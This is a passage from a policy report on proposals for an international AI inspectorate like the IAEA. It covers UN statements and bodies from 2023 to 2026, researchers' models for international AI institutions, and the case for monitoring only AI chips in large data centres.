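Hatz's selection of studies somewhat favours her conclusion, because researchers who think nuclear history is irrelevant rarely write studies that draw lessons from it. Her finding is also about how useful the comparison is for research, and does not show that an AI inspectorate would work. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), with which Hatz is affiliated, has since compared inspection regimes across 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Its researchers expect a future AI treaty to need a new model, probably a hybrid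 of the existing ones.

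## The United Nations and the idea of an AI agency

OpenAI's proposal for an inspectorate reached the United Nations within three weeks. Secretary-General Guterres spoke in favour of an AI agency at a press briefing in New York on 12 June 2023, but more cautiously than news reports suggested when they described him as backing an AI watchdog. The UN has since created two bodies to study and discuss AI, but neither can inspect data centres.

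### What Guterres said on 12 June 2023

The briefing was about online disinformation and hate speech, but Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together to discuss AI. According to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres replied that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. When a journalist asked him to expand, he said that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". He liked the IAEA because it was a solid institution built on expert knowledge and had some regulatory functions, "even if limited".

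He himself announced smaller steps. He would appoint a scientific advisory board within days and, after a UN summit in September, set up a high-level advisory body on AI to prepare further initiatives.

The Canadian site Global News ran Reuters' report under the headline *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). The Australian broadcaster SBS wrote in *There are growing calls for a global AI watchdog* that Guterres had "endorsed" a proposal by AI executives. Both outlets also quoted his conditional wording and his point about member states. "Backing" describes his attitude fairly, but he did not adopt anyone's detailed plan. He said that developers were now asking for regulation and that it was not clear exactly what some of them meant.

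Guterres did not mention compute, chips or data centres. Both news reports added that OpenAI had said such a body could track the use of computing power, so a hurried reader could easily have thought he supported such tracking too.

His other answers that day fit poorly with the idea of an inspectorate. He called a pause in AI development an interesting idea that would not solve the problem, because after some pauses "everything goes on the same". He also thought it practically impossible to write lasting rules for such a fast-changing technology. He preferred codes of conduct and other non-binding norms that governments and companies could keep revising, though he said some subjects, such as autonomous weapons, needed international law. But the IAEA's inspectors check whether countries keep binding promises. A similar AI agency would need a firm legal right to inspect and a quick way to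 change what its inspectors look for.

### How states could create an agency

The IAEA is separate from the UN Secretariat, the staff headed by the Secretary-General, and has its own founding treaty, called the Statute. Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, a conference of 81 countries approved the Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957.

An AI agency with similar powers would probably come into being in much the same way:

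1. A group of governments drafts a treaty, or the UN General Assembly calls a conference to do so.
2. Governments sign the treaty and ratify it under their own constitutions.
3. The treaty takes effect once an agreed number of countries have ratified it.
4. Each member passes laws that require companies on its territory to report to the agency and admit its inspectors.
5. The agency and each member agree on the details of inspections.

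The difficult negotiations would come in the first step. The table lists the questions governments would have to settle and how they answered them for nuclear technology.

| Question | Answer for nuclear technology | What is open for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A board of 35 countries takes most decisions | Whether the leading AI powers get permanent seats |
| Who has to join before it starts? | 18 countries, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States | Whether to start without the United States or China |
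| What must members declare? | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Chips, data centres, training runs or finished models, and above what size |
| What may inspectors see? | Separate agreements with each country set the limits | Whether they may examine a company's code and model parameters |
| What follows a violation? | The board reports it to the Security Council | What to do if the violator has a veto there |
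| How can members change the rules? | Amending the Statute takes a two-thirds vote and ratification by two-thirds of members | How to revise a compute threshold much faster than that |
| May a country leave? | The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it on three months' notice | What happens to a cluster built under the agency's supervision |

Slow amendments would be a particular problem for a rule about compute. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its board, but a quarter of a century later too few had ratified it for it to take effect. If the treaty contained a compute threshold, algorithmic progress could make the threshold useless before governments managed to change it. Governments could instead let the agency's board set the threshold, but they would then be accepting inspections without knowing how many of their companies' data centres the board might later include.

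The Secretariat has no inspection powers to grant. A country controls its own territory, so foreign inspectors normally need its government's consent to enter a data centre there. The Secretary-General can appoint advisers, publish reports and bring governments together. The General Assembly can create and fund a new UN body, but its resolutions cannot oblige a country to admit inspectors. The Security Council can impose inspections, as it did on Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China could veto any inspection of their own data centres.

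### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

Guterres spoke about AI again on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on the subject, convened by Britain. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity that would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". This went further than his June remarks by giving the proposed body a monitoring role, but he did not explain what it would monitor and again did not mention compute.

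Guterres was also less definite about which existing body an AI agency should resemble. He named the IAEA along with the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. The first two are based on treaties, but two UN organisations set up the climate panel in 1988 without one, and it has no inspection powers. A government could therefore agree with Guterres and still support only a scientific panel.

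Guterres acknowledged some difficulties with the nuclear comparison. Powerful models were already widely available, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". Baker had suggested three months earlier that inspectors could get around the last problem by counting chips. Nobody at the meeting proposed this, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Mozambique's deputy foreign minister mentioned computing power, but as one of several resources that the world shares unequally.

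Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments should first learn to test AI systems. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier models for misuse or safety, and predicted that any approach that failed would start with "grand policy ideas" unsupported by effective measurements. An agency founded that summer could have counted chips, but it would have had no agreed test for whether a model was dangerous.

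### The advisory body's verdict on an agency

The High-level Advisory Body on AI started work on 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity for a year, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Guterres had told the Security Council that they would report on the options for governing AI by the end of 2023.

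The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, published in December 2023, argued that the governance of AI should be "agile, networked, flexible", like the technology. It also set out five principles for new international institutions, which should be inclusive, serve the public interest, develop in step with rules on data, involve many kinds of participants worldwide, and rest on the UN Charter and international law, including human rights. None of the principles concerns inspection or a limit on compute.

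The members gave a clearer answer in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024. They had received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 detailed discussions with over 500 experts. They concluded that the case for an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers "has not been made thus far", and that governments had shown little interest in "an expensive new organization". They recommended a small AI office in the Secretariat instead.

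A serious accident or a much more dangerous model might strengthen the case for an agency, but governments might still not want to pay for one or submit to it. The members also wanted something the UN could realistically achieve within a year, which all but ruled out a treaty organisation. Their conclusion is good evidence of what governments would accept in 2024, but weaker evidence of whether inspections would work.

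The members left open the possibility of creating an agency later. They wrote that AI might eventually require stronger institutions, with functions such as verification, enforcement and emergency response. They discussed possible models near the end of the report, under the heading "An international AI agency?". They pointed out that the world wars had led to the modern international system and that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had led to agreements limiting their spread.

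The Advisory Body treated compute mainly as something that poor countries lack. Its members called compute one of the biggest barriers to entering the field. They wrote that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, though they admitted that this was a rough indicator, since most such clusters have no GPUs. They proposed a global fund to pay for shared computing resources, among other things. They came closest to the pause letter's concerns when they suggested that the AI office should first help countries discuss "risk thresholds" and safety frameworks, but they did not say whether compute should define those thresholds.

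### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, at a UN summit in September 2024. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the advisory body's recommendations helped inspire it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two of the institutions the body had recommended, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

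The panel summarises evidence for governments. The advisory body had modelled it partly on the climate panel and partly on a UN committee of scientists who assess research on the effects of atomic radiation, not on the IAEA. On 22 November 2026 the panel published a brief on helping countries build their AI capacity. The brief recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them, according to a UN news service report carried by allAfrica (2026).

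These are tests of finished products. The panel has no power to enter a data centre or demand a company's training records, so it must rely on published research and what companies choose to disclose.

The Global Dialogue is a forum where governments discuss AI policy. It first met in July 2026, and Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. In 2024, the advisory body had found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich countries belonged to all of them. Wider participation could make any later treaty more legitimate, but attending does not commit a country to inspections. The advisory body had wanted members to use the forum to share reports of serious AI incidents, but only voluntarily.

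At the General Assembly's annual gathering in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### The Bridgetown summit and shared GPUs

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, called on member states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

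A year might be enough for a voluntary framework. More than three and a half years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA's treaty coming into force, so a new inspectorate by November 2027 is very unlikely. Guterres appears to have meant something more modest. Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". This resembles the limits on growth discussed by OpenAI and in the pause letter in 2023, but he did not give a figure or propose a way to enforce it.

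Participants at the summit wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country access to a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. Xinhua also reported that the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Nobody at the summit is reported to have proposed tracking GPUs. Yudkowsky had wanted governments to do so to stop anyone from assembling a large cluster, which the delegates wanted more countries to have.

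The two aims can be compatible because the pools would probably be small by frontier standards. In 2024 the advisory body imagined shared facilities for small and medium-sized models, for example to train farmers in their own languages. A pool of 1,000 A100 chips, running at 35% of peak speed for 90 days, would perform about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly three times the estimated training compute of GPT-3, but a twenty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-4 and less than a tenth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

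Shared pools of chips could make oversight easier. Their managers would know who was using them, and donors could offer access to countries that accept inspections, much as the early IAEA combined safeguards with help on nuclear power. But the countries that need such pools are not the ones training frontier models, so this arrangement would not let inspectors into the largest clusters.

Guterres spoke to the Security Council the next day. He asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. He also raised the energy and water that data centres consume. In Xinhua's account, he did not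 propose an agency or a count of chips, but he now wanted governments to verify risks as well as study them.

### Which states want a central body

Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, made the clearest objection at the 2023 meeting. He opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and any attempt to impose rules across borders. He wanted national governments to lead in regulating AI and thought experts would need years to establish what the risks were.

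The American representative spoke that day of voluntary guidelines and a proposed declaration on military AI, but did not mention a new body. The American position has since hardened. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

China has consistently supported a leading role for the UN. In 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, favoured central coordination by the UN but wanted each country to set up AI governance suited to its own conditions. On 24 November 2026 his successor, Fu Cong, called the UN the "main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Fu also defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and criticised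 "technological barriers", a phrase that fits the American export controls on chips. Neither ambassador offered to admit inspectors. China might therefore welcome a UN body that widened access to AI but refuse one that counted its chips.

Britain's position in 2023 was ambiguous. Global News reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak supported the idea of an agency like the IAEA and wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. But when his foreign secretary addressed the Security Council in July, he relied on existing organisations and Britain's upcoming summit, and did not mention a new agency.

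Several smaller countries were more open to binding rules. According to the UN Security Council's record, Mozambique would negotiate a treaty to "govern and monitor" AI if credible evidence emerged that it threatened humanity's existence. Gabon wanted the UN to develop rules with "appropriate control mechanisms", and Ecuador called for a legally binding framework. Brazil and Ghana thought the UN's whole membership should take the lead, rather than the Security Council's fifteen members. The United Arab Emirates wanted common rules but warned that overregulation could hold back innovation in emerging countries. None of the fifteen members mentioned the IAEA.

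Most of the countries that spoke in favour of binding rules have few AI chips, so an agency that included only them would have almost no frontier data centres to inspect. But they have some influence as customers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in Bridgetown that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said this had to be a condition of the sale. A government could write such a condition into a contract without waiting for a treaty.

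## Researchers' classifications of international AI institutions

When Guterres named the IAEA, the aviation organisation and the climate panel in one speech in July 2023, he was pointing to three bodies that do different jobs. A week earlier, a group of researchers had suggested working out the jobs first and choosing the body afterwards. Lewis Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, called comparisons with existing organisations a useful start, but wrote that AI would be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. He wanted to ask which benefits and risks countries have to manage together, what functions this requires, and which organisations could perform them. (He is not the Ho who measured algorithmic progress.)

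Ho was summarising a longer paper with eleven authors, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). He and two others worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came from universities, including Bengio, who had signed the pause letter. People working for two companies that an AI agency would have inspected helped write the paper, which is a reason to look closely at how it treats inspection. But OpenAI's leaders had asked for inspectors seven weeks earlier.

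### Eight functions and four objectives

Ho and colleagues list eight functions an international body might perform. Four concern research and access to technology, and four concern rules. The table shows which functions they think would serve each of four objectives.

| Function | Spreading useful technology | Harmonising regulation | Safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
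| Support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distribute access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Set safety standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help countries apply the standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs such as compute | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

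The calls to watch or limit compute belong in the last two rows. Ho and colleagues mark those functions "yes" only for managing geopolitical risks. Their concern is governments that hold back from regulating AI because they fear falling behind. Such governments need someone to check that their rivals are following the same rules. Where no government has a reason to cheat, shared standards and national regulators might be enough to make development safe.

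Yudkowsky and OpenAI's leaders wanted monitoring for safety itself. Yudkowsky believed that one reckless company could endanger everyone. If so, Ho and colleagues' "maybe" for safe development has to become a "yes", because even a well-meaning government may overlook that company. Ho and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they do not settle this question, which was the main dispute of 2023.

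They also warn that adequate monitoring would be "highly difficult" across major geopolitical divides, though agreements to contain smaller rivalries might be feasible. Countries are therefore least likely to accept monitoring for the objective that most clearly needs it.

Controlling inputs has a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think countries might turn to such controls in the longer term, once cheaper training lets many people build dangerous systems. By then, each dangerous training run would also need fewer chips, so controls on chips would be less effective.

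Monitoring can also be much less intrusive than inspection. At the mild end, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change, and developers might register their training runs. In aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering work, international bodies examine whether each country has suitable rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. Detecting and inspecting large data centres is at the intrusive end. Ho and colleagues mention it only as something that "some observers" have asked about, and they expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

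### Four possible institutions

Ho and colleagues combine the eight functions into four model institutions. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would assess the evidence for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Its main difficulty would be that research on the risks of advanced AI was still thin. The IPCC's latest assessment, by comparison, had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. If governments nominated the experts, the commission would have no well-established science to protect it from political pressure.

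An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and help countries apply them, and might monitor compliance. Its precedents are the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. It would have to write standards quickly enough, decide which AI systems to cover and persuade countries to join.

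The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that lack it. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, to the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, and to the Atomic Development Authority in the American plan of 1946. Membership could be a reward for countries that accept safety rules. But a general-purpose model powerful enough to be useful may also be dangerous to share, and many people could not use it without better education and infrastructure.

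An AI Safety Project modeled on CERN would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to companies' models. The companies might refuse access for fear that someone would copy the models, and the project could draw safety experts away from the companies where they are most needed.

Of the four institutions Ho and colleagues describe, only the Governance Organization would need to monitor other people's compute. Governments could set up the other three without admitting inspectors, so a government's support for "an international AI body" is no evidence that it would open its data centres to them. Ho and colleagues do not claim that these four institutions are the best way to divide the work.

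### Where the calls of 2023 fit

In *International AI Institutions* (September 2023), Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos drew up a wider classification, sorting 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. They put OpenAI's inspectorate under enforcement. They put Marcus and Reuel's proposed agency under political consensus, because its main task would be to bring experts together to look for solutions. The other placements in the table follow from their definitions.

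| Model | Typical precedent | Calls from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | Afina and Lewis's scientific panel |
| Political consensus and norms | G7, G20 | Marcus and Reuel's agency; Guterres's codes of conduct |
| Coordination of regulation | ICAO | Guterres's comparison with aviation |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA safeguards | The pause letter's moratorium; Yudkowsky's ban and GPU tracking; OpenAI's inspectorate |
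| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None of the main calls |
| Joint research | CERN | OpenAI's idea of a project run by major governments |
| Distribution of benefits | Gavi | Guterres's wish for a UN body that helps countries benefit from AI |

Some of the calls do not fit these classifications well. Yudkowsky wanted governments to make agreements and enforce them themselves. He did not ask for an agency, and Maas and Villalobos leave treaties without institutions to later research. Altman proposed an American licensing agency to the Senate. This belongs to a different approach, in which a country regulates AI at home and hopes that the effects spread abroad. The US export controls on chips are another example.

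The classification also shows that the phrase "an IAEA for AI" is ambiguous. Maas and Villalobos mention the IAEA or its work under four of their seven models. The agency coordinates nuclear regulation, verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material, receives early warnings of nuclear accidents and keeps a reserve of fuel. A politician who endorses the comparison may mean any of these functions, but only verification resembles what OpenAI proposed.

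The term "CERN for AI" is just as unclear. Andrea Miotti proposed a consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI, much like the version Wasil discusses, and a ban on training above a set amount of compute anywhere else. LAION, which promotes open-source AI, wanted only a public research centre under democratic oversight, with at least 100,000 advanced chips and no need for inspectors.

Maas and Villalobos conclude that most proposals are vague about what the new institution would look like. They add that governments now tend to extend existing bodies and rules instead of founding new ones, so a large number of proposals is weak evidence that any government wants a new institution.

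### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) was by far the most detailed proposal in the review. It suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than inspect companies or data centres. Some of its contributors also worked on the two classifications. Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both this proposal and the July paper, and Villalobos contributed to it before reviewing it with Maas. Reuel and two Microsoft employees were also co-authors. Because of this overlap, agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

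The idea comes mainly from aviation. ICAO sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country does not meet the standards. A government that wants its airlines to fly to large markets therefore has a strong reason to comply. For AI, the process would run like this:

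1. The organisation agrees on standards with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies. A small country can ask the organisation to do the technical monitoring on its behalf.
3. The organisation audits the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and then certifies the country or refuses to.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that involve AI from uncertified ones. They may also stop exporting AI chips to them.

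Trager and colleagues suggest that countries might have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified. International agreements often fail because punishing an offender is costly and each government waits for another to do it. Under this arrangement, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act to stop it. But if one very large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

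The example rules would require licences for models trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP (about a twentieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4), for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres would have to account for the chips they buy, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

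The two thresholds are reasonably consistent for the chips of the time. At 35% of peak speed, 1,000 A100s need about 106 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. But 1,000 H100s need only about 33 days, so a data centre just below the limit could complete a licensable run in about a month without having to report it. Trager and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that total computing speed may be a better measure than chip count. They also expect to adjust the compute threshold as algorithms improve.

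This design protects companies' secrets better than OpenAI's does. If American officials supervise American companies, foreign inspectors have no chance to learn how those companies train their models. But other countries then have to trust the American officials, and auditors who check a regulator may miss problems that the regulator missed or chose to ignore.

The trade penalty is also harder to apply to AI than to aviation. A plane has to land, and officials know which airline it belongs to, but a customs officer cannot tell whether engineers designed a car part with the help of a model trained in an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that existing methods would need further development. Withholding chips would be simpler, because chips have to cross a border.

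They limited the scheme to civilian AI, arguing that arms control is slow and that companies did most of the leading work. In 2022, US companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Limiting the scheme this way makes agreement easier but leaves out any military superintelligence project, the kind of project that Hendrycks and colleagues expected rivals to sabotage.

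Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to set milestones and governments to agree on the structure within six months. The countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 instead promised to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives."

### A regime complex

In spring 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, by Klein and Patrick, predicted a "regime complex" rather than a single institution. This is a set of overlapping bodies with different members and tasks, and none in charge of the rest. The world already deals with climate change this way. The IPCC assesses the science, treaties set goals, separate funds and development banks pay for projects, and groups of governments, cities and companies make their own commitments.

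Klein and Patrick expect the bodies for AI to together perform four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards and bringing national rules closer together, sharing the benefits of AI, and protecting collective security. Different countries could take part in each. Most of the world might join a scientific panel while a few allies agree on stricter standards, and countries would not have to wait for a treaty.

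The prediction of many overlapping bodies has held up. The UN has created separate bodies for science and for discussion, and governments have also held AI summits outside the UN. But such a broad prediction is easy to fulfil, and it leaves open whether any of these bodies will monitor compute. Klein and Patrick doubt that the IAEA is a good model, and see more promise in voluntary codes of conduct and measures that build trust, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

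The researchers acknowledge that dividing the work among several institutions has disadvantages. With nobody in charge, some tasks may go undone while several institutions do the same work, and a government that dislikes one institution can turn to another or found a rival. Their functions can also conflict. For example, a fund that supplies compute to poorer countries and a group of exporters that restricts chips could easily work against each other.

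The Financial Action Task Force gives some reason for optimism about small groups. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 without a treaty, and its standards have since spread far beyond them. Banks tend to avoid countries on its blacklist, so governments have a financial reason to cooperate. Klein and Patrick think a similar body could rate countries' AI rules and discourage companies from investing where standards are low. They also warn that rival groups, such as one around China, might copy the method and divide the world further.

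### An IAEA for AI backed by control over chips

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge returned to the IAEA in a paper that he wrote in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, agreed that one agency would not be enough and described four institutions that support one another:

- **National regulation.** Companies notify their government before a frontier training run, and later perhaps need its approval. Auditors receive reports on how the largest data centres use their chips.
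- **An International AI Agency.** It harmonises the national rules, monitors whether countries and companies keep them, and promotes access to AI. Inspections of data centres come last, after years of less intrusive work.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members refuse to export large quantities of the newest AI chips to countries that do not meet the agency's standards.
- **A joint project of the United States and its allies.** Governments and companies carry out frontier training runs together at secure sites, and the remaining separate projects eventually join.

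The chips agreement gives countries a reason to join, which the 2023 proposals for an agency mostly lacked. Belfield takes this incentive from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. Chips suit this purpose better than uranium because new generations appear so often that a stockpile soon loses its value. A country that broke the rules would fall behind within a few years even if it kept its existing chips.

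Whether this works depends largely on China. During the Cold War, both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so a country seeking a reactor could not get easier terms by going from one to the other. Klein and Patrick doubt that the United States and China would agree on similar conditions for AI, and fear that strict Western terms would drive buyers to China. Belfield in effect replies that China will not have comparable chips to sell for years, because the supply chain is so hard to copy. If he is right, the threat to withhold chips is strong for now but weakens as Chinese manufacturers improve.

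Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese resentment of the export controls, and Western fears of espionage. He argues that his plan would be less hostile than the existing controls because it would offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips. But an agency that did not cover China, the second-largest AI power, could not do what Yudkowsky or OpenAI's leaders wanted, because Chinese projects would continue outside it.

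The plan also depends on frontier training continuing to require enormous computing power. Belfield assumes that the largest run of 2030 could take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, and use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power. He admits that the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. The plan relies on American leadership too, and the Trump administration might accept a club led by the United States, such as the forum Altman proposed in July 2026.

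### One reporting rule under three models

Suppose countries agree that developers must report any training run above 10^26 FLOP before it starts. The rule is the same in each column of the table, but different people have to implement it.

| Task | Inspectorate like the IAEA | Certification of countries | Regime complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | The agency's members or board | The certifying organisation, with regulators and companies | Each country or group of countries, perhaps with advice from a scientific panel |
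| Receive the reports | The national regulator, which informs the agency | The national regulator | National regulators, which may share them |
| Check for unreported runs | The agency's inspectors | The national regulator, which the organisation audits | National regulators, sometimes with reviews by other countries |
| Punish violations | The UN Security Council or member states | Other members, by restricting trade | National courts, chip exporters or nobody |

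If a company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP without reporting it, the inspectorate might learn of it from the data centre's electricity use or from an informant. Inspectors would then visit and try to establish what the chips had been used for. If they found a violation and the government refused to act, they could refer the case to the Security Council, where an American or Chinese veto might end it.

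Under certification, a company's own government is supposed to catch it if it fails to report a training run. If the government does so and fines the company, the country has met its obligations and keeps its certificate. If the government ignores the violation and the auditors notice, all of the country's companies may lose access to foreign markets, even those that reported every run. Industry therefore has a reason to press its government to enforce the rules. This pressure would be much weaker in the United States, because few countries could do without American software and chips.

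In a regime complex, the outcome depends on where the company is, and the thresholds may not match. For example, a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have crossed the European Union's threshold but not the American one of 2023. A company could also move its training to a country that requires no reports. But a regime complex can start at once, while the other two arrangements have to wait for governments to found an organisation.

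Of these tasks, a scientific commission could only advise on the threshold. To do that, it would have to work much faster than the IPCC, which publishes a full assessment every six or seven years.

### Participation, speed and scope

The classifications split a vague question about an agency into several that governments could answer separately, but they were less helpful on how to get the leading AI powers to take part. Ho and colleagues note that a club of like-minded countries can decide more quickly but may find it harder to enlist others later. Klein and Patrick prefer to have both clubs and universal bodies, but neither approach would get inspectors into American and Chinese data centres. Maas and Villalobos cite a modestly hopeful finding that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical standards even where their governments will not cooperate on ethical ones.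 Such cooperation might make possible a common method for counting the FLOP in a training run.

Each additional member makes standards slower to agree on and change. Trager and colleagues want the organisation to update its standards rapidly and pass the changes on to national regulators. None of these papers explains how a government could keep its parliament involved if a foreign body changed the rules every few months. Belfield accepts a slow start and expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades, which may be realistic but is too slow for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's fears.

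On scope, Ho and colleagues point out that billions of people already used AI, and that a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. A compute threshold is the simplest way to exempt ordinary AI, and Belfield relies on one, as do Trager and colleagues. Both proposals also limit the hardware they cover. Trager and colleagues count only "data-center-quality chips", and Belfield would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, so neither plan would require people to register gaming computers.

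## From every GPU to the chips in large data centres

Yudkowsky wanted governments to track every GPU sold. Most researchers who worked out how monitoring might function excluded gaming computers and covered only AI chips, usually only in large numbers. This makes monitoring much cheaper and less intrusive, but some training runs will be too small to detect. How much that matters depends on what people can do with a small run, which increases each year.

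### Why researchers exempted gaming computers

In March 2023, Shavit distinguished AI chips from gaming GPUs. The H100, an AI chip, exchanges data with other chips about 14 times as fast as a top gaming card, so developers do nearly all large training runs on AI chips. A government can therefore monitor most of these runs by tracking only AI chips.

Shavit also had an ethical reason. People can run a copied model at home, so a government that used hardware to enforce rules on its use would have to police citizens' own computers. He called this "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds" and preferred to control how developers create the most dangerous models. He also saw an advantage in being unable to detect small training runs, because an authoritarian government could not use his system to suppress ordinary research.

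Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who also sat on Anthropic's board, made a similar proposal that April. His *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) suggested that the US government track chips above a certain capability and require a licence to bring large numbers of them together. Without these measures, he argued, developers could use undeclared chips to escape other rules. He thought the United States generally over-regulates, and he was less certain of the danger than Yudkowsky.

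Muehlhauser gave the threshold in the October 2022 export controls as an example. It would have been a poor choice for a register because it would have missed Nvidia's A800, a chip well suited to large training runs. The A800 fell below the controls' link-speed limit, but its links were six times as fast as a gaming card's. The US government dropped the link-speed test a year later. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their lists of controlled chips at least annually.

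Their 2024 overview proposes five safeguards against the misuse of compute rules, the first of which is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. They argue that worries about privacy and state power are most serious if governments monitor every kind of computing at every scale. The hardware for frontier models is a small and distinct category that inspectors can recognise without looking closely at what else people do with computers.

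Cost also separates the two groups. Executive Order 14110 provided for identity checks on foreign customers who rent enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues put the price of such training at $100 million or more, beyond the reach of any consumer, university laboratory or start-up. Their calculation uses GPT-4's compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is only a fifth of the order's threshold, and a price of $5.60 an hour for each H100. At the same hourly price, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $520 million.

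### How many chips and how many owners

Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the chips produced with the most advanced manufacturing processes, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The number of these chips rose quickly after ChatGPT's release. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing hardware grew from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the following year, according to Epoch AI. If each chip cost $15,000 to $30,000, the second figure corresponds to 1.3 to 2.6 million chips. That number is manageable for a register because manufacturers and their large customers already keep sales records.

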